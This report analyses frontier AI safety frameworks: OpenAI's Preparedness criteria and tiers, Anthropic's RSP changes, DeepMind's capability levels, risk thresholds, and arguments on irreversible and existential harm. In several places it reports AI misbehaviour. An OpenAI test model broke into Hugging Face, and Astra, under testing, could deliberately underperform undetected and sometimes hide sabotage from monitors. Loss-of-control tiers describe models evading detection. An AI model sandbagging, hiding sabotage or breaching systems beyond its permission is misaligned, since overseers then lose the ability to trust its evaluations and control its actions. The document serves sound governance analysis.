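The criteria make most sense as a rule about when to act. If a harm builds slowly and people can repair it, a company can release a model, watch how people use it and correct the faults. That approach fails when a harm arrives all at once or nobody can stop it, so the company has to find the danger before release, which is what thresholds and advance safeguards are for. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, makes a version of this argument in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It argues that certain risks warrant special governance measures partly because their impacts could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

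Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must withhold a model with High capability in a tracked area until it has sufficient safeguards, and it must generally halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable ones. Few people would want it to halt development because a model writes slightly biased job advertisements. Meta similarly argues for concentrating on the most urgent catastrophes instead of spreading its effort over many theoretical risks. OpenAI adds that companies can learn about existing risks from past deployments, but that harms nobody has yet seen may need safeguards in advance.

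This argument also explains the "or". A sudden attack on the power grid is worth preparing for even if engineers can restore power, because nobody can prevent the first day's losses once it has begun. So the criterion is easier to defend as a test of whether a response would come too late than as a test of irreversibility.

The argument is weaker for slow harms because it relies on someone noticing them and paying for the repair, and that may not be the developer. A developer can leave a harm out of its framework because a government could remedy it, while the government does nothing because it has seen no test results. OpenAI says it reviews its categories periodically and when it learns significant new information, so it could add a slow harm before the harm becomes permanent. But it would need to keep measuring the harm to know when to add it.

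### The affordance analysis

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, using affordance theory, which studies what an object allows or pushes people to do. A low fence, for example, discourages people from crossing a field but does not stop them. They classify the parts of OpenAI's framework by how strongly each one pushes, from allowing an action, through encouraging and requesting it, to demanding it. People can get around anything weaker than a demand or a refusal.

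The team compared OpenAI's chosen risks with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Alexander Saeri also helped build. It found that the framework requests some evaluation in three subdomains, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. Coverage is partial even within the first three. In the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons, for example, OpenAI commits to testing for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities but not for help with lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

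Coggins and colleagues found no risk that OpenAI's framework requires the company to evaluate. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group or decide without it. The board can reverse such a decision, but nothing in the document compels it to act, so the team counts this as a request for oversight. Coggins and colleagues also object to three of the entry criteria, arguing that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or "instantaneous or irremediable".

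OpenAI can fairly reply that covering 3 of the 24 subdomains doesn't mean covering only an eighth of the danger, because the repository gives one subdomain to unequal performance across groups and one to weapons and mass harm. Many of the other 21 contain few plausible routes to thousands of deaths. Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI tests for risks outside the framework. When it released o3 and o4-mini, it reported tests for hallucination, bias, deception and several other problems.

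The finding about demands is true but not very informative about OpenAI. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but any voluntary policy would fail by that standard, including one that listed all 24 subdomains. They examined one company's document and did not systematically study how it interacts with regulation. Legal duties can make promises harder to ignore, although OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not the one they examined, for California's law.

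Their objection to the criteria still holds despite these replies. For tests outside the framework, no agreed result requires OpenAI to add safeguards. If a new model proved twice as persuasive as the last one, OpenAI could publish the figure and release the model the same day without breaking the Preparedness Framework. The criteria are a reasonable way to decide which risks deserve the most expensive precautions, but they don't justify having no threshold for harms that are severe but slow.

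### The announced rewrite

OpenAI may change the criteria. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, appeared to be close to the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, describes both as evidence of growing risk.

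OpenAI kept using the existing framework, and on 1 September it applied it in *Path to Astra* to designate Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. It isn't clear whether this is the promised rewrite or a separate document. *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards again in November, but no rewritten Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December 2026. Until one does, the five criteria of April 2025 still stand, and nobody outside the company can tell whether "instantaneous or irremediable" will remain among them.

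OpenAI's more recent proposals focus more on how far capabilities should advance than on which harms to track. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model does. Monitoring also matters for the fifth criterion, because people can remedy a slow harm only if they notice it in time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That could be soon enough to stop an intruder who needs a day to cross a network, but it would be too late for an attack that does its damage in the first minute.

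## Capability tiers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind judge how dangerous each new model is mainly by ranking what it can do. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known poison, and the company must add safeguards when a model has that ability. Capability tiers are a ranked series of these thresholds.

Companies rank capability mainly because they can test it before any customer uses the model. They can give a new model a virology problem or a web browser to break into, whereas they can count the deaths from an attack only after it happens. Testing capability also does not require them to predict how attackers and defenders will behave.

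A company can also set a threshold years before a model might reach it. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, says it wrote the first version in 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces, to address risks that might emerge later. Under what it calls "if-then" commitments, the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level.

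A tier measures an ability, so readers have to infer the harm from it. A higher tier may mean that more people could die, or that the damage would spread further or last longer. It may also mean only that a less skilled person could now cause the same harm.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each capability it tracks. It defines High capabilities as ones that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where a vector is a route to that harm. Critical capabilities could open up a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to severe harm with no close precedent. The framework requires safeguards before release for models with High capabilities, and during development as well for those with Critical capabilities.

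OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical capability refer to the same severe harm and differ formally only in novelty. A model that helps a thousand amateurs make the same known poison would be High, while one that makes possible a new kind of attack that only just reaches OpenAI's threshold for severe harm would be Critical, even if the amateurs killed more people in total.

The detailed thresholds reflect the size of the harm more, but unevenly. In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what people could achieve without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI expects such a model to make attacks more likely and more frequent, but doesn't say that each attack would be worse.

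One of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's Critical tier in biology is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top class, which includes smallpox and plague. OpenAI associates this with high mortality, easy transmission, possibly millions of deaths and "few available societal safeguards". These harms are clearly more severe and widespread than those in the tier below.

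Alternatively, the model may be able to make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish, using laboratory equipment without human help. A regulated threat can be a known pathogen, so the weapon may be no worse than one a novice could make with a model rated High.

The users described in these thresholds are more skilled at higher tiers, from novices at High to experts at Critical. Experts can already make many known threats, so help with those matters most to novices, but even experts may be unable to create a new threat without help. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, because it thinks biological weapons could do more damage. It could therefore underestimate the chemical weapons risk from a model that is better at chemistry than at biology.

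OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. The model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. OpenAI mainly describes a larger volume of familiar attacks, which increases the breadth of harm.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack strategy when given only a goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists when the attack begins. OpenAI warns that one actor could then cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It gives no number of deaths here, and the threshold doesn't depend on whether the victims could restore what they lost.

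The cyber threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels", but "severity" here refers to software flaws. Security engineers call a flaw severe if it gives an intruder a lot of control, so a severe flaw in a video game may matter less than a mild one in a water pump.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement measure the speed of research. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI aims to have made progress on security by the time a model reaches High.

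### Three tiers for regulators

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has three tiers instead of two, and those for cyber offence and CBRN closely follow the Preparedness Framework.

| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control | Preparedness level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no better than public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes multi-step tasks; deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily | None |
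| 2 | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Works at roughly an expert's level; reliably evades several methods of detection | High, for cyber and CBRN |
| 3 | Finds zero-day exploits in many well-defended systems, or carries out new attacks from a goal alone | Helps experts create new threats, or makes a biological threat without human help | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion of human control | Critical, for cyber and CBRN |

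OpenAI's examples show that the tiers depend little on breadth. Tier 1 for cyber includes coordinated campaigns that affect several organisations. Tier 2 requires the model to substantially help "small organizations", a condition about the user that High lacks. A model that helped only a large intelligence agency might not meet this condition, although the agency could probably do more damage.

The loss-of-control tiers do not match the self-improvement thresholds, since a model could make AI research five times faster while its operators could still see everything it did, or evade monitoring without speeding up research. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement. Tier 3 comes close to a test of reversibility, because people are unlikely to regain control of a model if they can't tell they have lost it.

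### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as past a threshold solely because it cannot rule that out. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

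Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

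In expert-led tests, Astra combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

These results are strong evidence of the ability that the threshold describes. But the published examples come from browser software and an operating system, while the first condition for Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI had to judge how far the results apply to, say, a power station's control system. None of the tests measured how much damage an attack would do, which is consistent with a tier that ranks ability.

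Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), these included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment test that a model must pass before anyone at the company uses it. OpenAI also monitors everything such models do internally, including the reasoning they write out before acting. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computation.

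OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards, such as software that screens conversations, are meant to catch the rest.

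The *Safety overview* also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. Tier 2 for loss of control requires a model to evade detection "reliably" across a variety of methods, so Astra's classification would depend on how often it can hide sabotage. OpenAI announces Astra's cyber level in the overview but no loss-of-control tier. It adds that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests.

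On 5 November, OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reports that OpenAI claims its researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

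Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating, but OpenAI offers Astra widely and GPT-6 Cyber to few people. It blocks most of the dangerous uses of Astra, and it lets GPT-6 Cyber's users do advanced security work. The tier therefore determines how much protection OpenAI must have in place, not who may use a model. The remaining risk depends heavily on the users.

The Critical level also has no upper limit. A future model ten times better than Astra at hacking hospitals would get the same rating, much as the top category of the US military's severity scale covers both one death and a million. This may also cause a legal problem, because the EU's Code of Practice requires at least one tier that a model has not yet reached, and Astra appears to have reached the highest cyber tier in the published Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier, unless its fuller internal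 document already has one.

### Anthropic's move away from AI Safety Levels

Anthropic originally matched each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of required safeguards. Higher levels have stricter safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-2 safeguards for all models by default and more at each threshold. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having passed that threshold.

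Version 3.0 replaced this structure in February 2026, and Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by May. The table compares the old and new thresholds, drawing on *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

| Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Since version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|
| CBRN-3: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use CBRN weapons | CB-1: helps with non-novel chemical or biological weapons |
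| CBRN-4: substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons | CB-2: helps with novel chemical or biological weapons |
| AI R&D-4: fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | No equivalent |
| AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates the rate of effective scaling | AI research threshold: compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Cyber operations: under assessment, with no threshold | No mention |
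| No equivalent | High-stakes sabotage: a model with extensive access could manipulate how its successors are trained or deployed |

The change from CBRN-4 to CB-2 affects how the policy records severity. Under the old policy, the two weapons thresholds differed mainly in who received the help, someone with a science degree or a state's team of experts. The new pair separates known weapons from new ones. In the February text, CB-2 concerned weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters such as COVID-19, so the higher threshold represents a worse outcome as well as a more capable model. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026).

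Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5, its September 2026 model, to be at CB-1 but not at CB-2. For models at CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, including controls against theft of the weights and software that blocks dangerous requests. A CB-1 judgement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has shown the model can help a beginner make a weapon. Anthropic writes that it has added safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

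Anthropic's AI research threshold measures speed, as OpenAI's does. Version 3.0 did not make clear whether it meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress in AI capabilities, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. This is harder to achieve, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. But Anthropic requires only a doubling, while one of OpenAI's tests for Critical requires producing a generation of models in a fifth of the time. The baselines also differ, so the same model could reach one company's threshold but not the other's.

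Anthropic describes catastrophic risk mainly in terms of likelihood. It recommends that, at certain thresholds, every developer should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to do this itself regardless of what its competitors do. It also removed language that implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, although it later added that it remains free to pause. The policy no longer specifies safeguards two levels ahead, which Anthropic now considers "overly rigid", according to Williams and Freund.

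Part of Anthropic's reasoning undermines the case for capability tiers. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to come out before such trials end. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but described the assessments as more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in its new policy.

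A company can also be tempted not to declare that it has passed a threshold when doing so triggers burdensome requirements. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for the change. They were rather negative about the new policy at first, and still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken theirs. They came to see it more favourably because Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses overall risk, and because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. OpenAI, however, did declare Astra Critical and accepted delays.

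Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest the company may think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave a model its highest cyber rating in the same year. The two companies may disagree about how severe a cyberattack can be, or Anthropic may handle cyber risk elsewhere.

### Google DeepMind and the Chinese red lines

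Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. They cover misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the acceleration and automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's approach to models that could undermine human control is more tentative.

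Google DeepMind includes severity in its definitions of misuse levels. For example, a model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Deciding whether a model meets this definition requires testing, plus estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm it would cause. Because there is only one CBRN level, a model that helps with a known poison can get the same classification as one that helps design a new epidemic pathogen.

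Google DeepMind says it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, and it recommends how well to protect model weights from theft at each capability level, using a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommends roughly RAND's second security level for the misuse levels, and the fourth, which is meant to resist state-backed attackers, for a model that could fully automate the work of AI researchers. Matching security to the worst possible use makes sense because nobody can recall stolen weights.

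Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. If the model crosses a red line, which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The assessment covers what the model can do, where people will use it and who might misuse it. Moving from yellow to red therefore means that an unacceptable outcome is closer, though the possible harm may be the same at both lines.

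### What each step up changes

A higher tier can stand for quite different changes, depending on the company and the risk.

| Step | Worse harm? | Wider harm? | Harder to undo? | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology: up to High | No | More attacks | No | Novices can create known threats |
| OpenAI, biology: High to Critical | Yes, if the threat is new | Yes, if it spreads easily | Partly, as society has few safeguards | Or the model works without people |
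| OpenAI, cyber: up to High | Not necessarily | More attacks | No | Attacks take less labour |
| OpenAI, cyber: High to Critical | Probably, as the targets matter more | Possibly | Not specified | The flaws or methods are new |
| OpenAI, self-improvement: High to Critical | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly, if people lose control | Research is faster |
| OpenAI, loss of control: Tier 2 to Tier 3 | Not specified | Not specified | Probably, as people may not notice | The model is abler and stealthier |
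| Anthropic: CB-1 to CB-2 | Yes | Probably | Not specified | The weapon is new |
| Anthropic: up to the AI research threshold | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Progress is faster |
| Google DeepMind: up to a misuse level | Expected harm rises at a severe scale | Not specified | Not specified | Attackers get more help |

None of the three companies uses reversibility to define a tier, though OpenAI considered a similar property when choosing which risks to track. The clearest increases in severity are in biology, where developers can compare a new threat with past epidemics.

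Often the main change is that an attack takes less skill or labour, which can matter as much as a worse weapon. Suppose 10,000 experts in the world could make a certain pathogen, and one person in a million would want to use it in any given year. The expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a model then lets 10 million people with basic training try, and the same proportion want to, there will be ten attempts a year. Even if only one attempt in 20 succeeds, there will be an attack every two years on average, and expected deaths will be 50 times as high although each attack is no worse.

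The calculation requires figures for how many people would try and how many would succeed. A capability test might help estimate how many would succeed, but not how many would try.

### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies should decide directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. British and Dutch limits on industrial accidents work in much the same way.

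The main argument for risk thresholds is that a capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. If a company sets a capability threshold at "helps novices create known threats", somebody can reasonably ask why it didn't choose a lower or higher level. A risk threshold provides a reason that others can check and dispute. Without one, a company may set its capability thresholds at whatever level lets its next model count as safe.

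Suppose a company accepts an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 per year in the chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. It estimates that 50 groups try every year and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. A model can then add at most two in a million to each group's chance (50 × 0.000002 = 0.0001), so the company should set the capability threshold where a model triples that chance.

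The same example shows why developers hesitate. If 500 groups try every year instead of 50, the model can add only a tenth as much to each group's chance of success before it reaches the threshold, which falls from a tripling of that chance to a 20% increase. Nobody knows how many groups try, because there is no record of would-be attackers, and no experiment can measure a chance of a few in a million.

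Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung largely accept this objection. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use risk thresholds more directly in those decisions.

This is a sensible compromise, and it is more attractive because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its models had passed a capability threshold. The objection to risk thresholds depends on companies being able to measure capability fairly well. Risk estimates are still less certain, because they add doubts about attackers and defences to the same doubts about capability, but the gap in reliability is smaller than the objection implies.

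Developers also cannot entirely avoid judging risk. OpenAI releases a High or Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so someone must decide what is sufficient. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards are a weak commitment because they give no level of assurance. It also expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cyber.

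In its newer framework, OpenAI commits to considering the scale and probability of the remaining harm and to recording why it finds the risk acceptable and when that justification may stop holding. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic likewise assesses overall risk and the marginal risk its own models add. Both companies therefore make the kind of estimate that a risk threshold needs. If they also published the level of risk they would not accept, outsiders could see whether that level changed when a valuable model came close to it.

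A company that sets its own limit decides how much danger to impose on people who have no say. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should ultimately set the limits. The harm floors in California, New York and Illinois specify a size of harm but not a probability.

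## The case for a separate class of irreversible and unbounded harm

Capability tiers put the worst outcomes at the top of a scale. Some philosophers and risk theorists object that a catastrophe from which nobody recovers differs in kind from a large one that people survive, and so needs its own class and its own rules. Someone can accept the separate class without the separate rules, and still want to weigh unrecoverable harms by ordinary costs and benefits.

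### Bostrom's grid and Ord's lost potential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by whether they affect one person, a group or all of humanity, and by whether those affected could recover. People can recover from an endurable risk or find ways to cope with it. A terminal risk kills them or cripples them so badly that they can no longer live the sort of life they want. Genocide, for example, is terminal for a whole people. A risk that is both global and terminal is existential, meaning that it would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war counts as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, although Bostrom stresses that this doesn't make it acceptable.

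A later version in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extends scope to future generations. A crushing risk is one that causes death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| A region or group | One more vehicle in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
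| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Many generations | Loss of one beetle species | A dark age | Ageing |
| Nearly all future generations | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

Permanence alone does not make a risk existential in this grid. A burnt Picasso and a fatal car crash are both irreversible losses, but each generation barely notices the loss of the painting, and the crash kills one person.

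Bostrom's case for giving existential risks priority has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An existential catastrophe would remove the value of all the lives that people could otherwise have lived afterwards.
2. There could be very many of those lives. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, at about a century each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.
3. A life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person exists yet.
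4. The value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
5. Therefore, reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives, or 100 million.

The third premise is the most disputed. If only people alive today count, extinction means about 8 billion deaths, which is 1% more than a war that kills 99% of them. On Bostrom's premises, the difference between that war and extinction is far larger than the difference between peace and the war, because the war's survivors could rebuild.

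The argument ranks risks by multiplying probability by loss, as an insurer would, and existential risks come first because the loss is so large. Even if all its premises hold, it doesn't lead to a new decision rule. Bostrom suggests maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, but he calls this a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes permanence more central in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as one that locks humanity into a bad set of futures, through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or an unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he explained that extinction would destroy humanity's entire future as well as its present, and that other outcomes could destroy the same potential. Civilisation survives in a dystopia, so a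 death count could miss the harm. A worldwide dictatorship that killed few people and damaged little property might stay below the minimum harm thresholds in US state law, but it would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if it lasted forever.

However, it is hard to establish that a harm will last forever. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the meaning of "existential catastrophe" unclear, and asks whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. Suppose a coup reduces the chance of a good long-term future from 50% to 1%. Most of the expected value is gone, but the potential arguably remains, because recovery is still possible. A policy that covers only irreversible outcomes would exclude this coup if it defined them by lost potential, but include it if it defined them by lost expected value.

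### The ruin argument

A gambler who loses some money can keep playing, but one who loses everything is out of the game. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call the second outcome ruin and argue that a society should never risk it. For harm that stays local, they recommend comparing costs with benefits. For harm that can spread through a whole system and destroy it, they argue as follows:

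1. Some actions carry a non-zero probability of ruin for the whole system, such as human extinction.
2. Ruin lasts for all future time, so its cost is infinite.
3. Any non-zero probability multiplied by an infinite cost is infinite.
4. The possible gains from the action are finite.
5. Therefore, no gain can justify the action, and anyone who proposes it must first show with near-certainty that it is safe.

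Taleb and colleagues also argue that repeating a small risk of ruin enough times makes ruin likely. If each exposure has a probability p of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after n independent exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. They conclude that a society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable, because the reasoning that makes one small risk seem reasonable will make the next one seem reasonable too.

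The rule applies only where the exposure is systemic and the tails are fat, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined. Taleb and colleagues exempt small amounts of nuclear power because an accident can be terrible but stays local, and engineers have studied the risks at length. They would severely limit genetically modified crops because these can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. But a gene could spread everywhere and do little damage, so the case against the crops also needs evidence that the spreading genes could be ruinous.

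The infinite cost in the second premise is the argument's weakest point. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the cost of human extinction would be enormous but finite, and a large enough gain or a small enough probability could outweigh it. Even if the cost is infinite, the rule gives no way to choose between options that all carry some risk of it. A society that refuses a new vaccine technology, for example, still faces some chance that a pandemic will end civilisation. If accepting and refusing the technology both have an infinite expected cost, someone has to compare the probabilities, which is the calculation the rule was supposed to replace. Bostrom rejects the maximin rule (choose the action with the best worst case) on similar grounds. Nobody can eliminate existential risk, so the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does.

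The calculation about repetition is correct, but it assumes that the risk doesn't fall with each exposure. If the first exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Repetition is therefore a good reason to limit a society's cumulative risk, but it doesn't require banning every individual risk.

A more modest argument still holds despite these objections. Trial and error can't work when the first failure destroys the system. Taleb and colleagues suggest instead studying how harm could spread through the system, which analysts can sometimes establish without knowing any probabilities. This supports separate rules for such harms, under which the developer has to make the case for safety before acting, and an absence of past accidents is only weak evidence of safety.

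### Red lines and intolerable risks

The nearest equivalents to this separate class in AI policy are red lines, which prohibit something outright. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea partly to arms control, where treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines require "prohibition rather than managed mitigation". The landmine treaty shows that states also prohibit weapons whose harm is bounded, since a mine usually injures only the people close to it.

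The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two civil-society organisations manage, asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. It launched in September 2025 with over 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and the number has since passed 300. The call refers to "universally unacceptable risks" and doesn't mention irreversibility, but an accompanying explanation says the main purpose of red lines is to prevent "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms".

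The campaign's examples are broader than that purpose. They include AI systems that decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but also mass surveillance and chatbots that pretend to be human. There are good reasons to ban chatbots from posing as people, but someone who discovers the deception can often recover from it. The termination principle is the example closest to a rule about reversibility. It would prohibit developing any system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of it.

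The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes much closer to the ruin argument. It says that a breakout of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "cannot be allowed to happen even once". As in the ruin argument, uncertainty leads to a stricter rule: the treaty also prohibits work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it.

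Intolerable-risk thresholds are less absolute. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company can cross one if its safeguards are good enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines intolerable risk broadly, to include severe damage to people's safety, rights or finances, greater inequality, and unwanted shifts in social norms. The harm doesn't have to be irreversible. The paper recommends policies that prevent such harms from ever occurring, with thresholds well below the level at which a risk becomes severe. This applies the more modest rule about timing to a wider class of harms.

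Negotiators would have little national law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing prohibitions mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI, while the international debate focuses on what models can do. The areas missing from national practice include those with the highest potential severity.

It is also hard to write a rule that an inspector can check. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines. One participant warned that as a red line becomes more concrete, it becomes "more decoupled" from the abstract risk behind it. Another called red lines the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy. The termination principle illustrates both points. An inspector can time how long an operator takes to switch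 off a system in a drill, but a quick shutdown doesn't prove that the operator could regain control of a system that resisted.

### Every death is irreversible

Critics of a separate class can point out that irreversible harm happens every day in hospitals, on roads and in kitchens, so a rule that prohibited any risk of it would prohibit nearly every activity.

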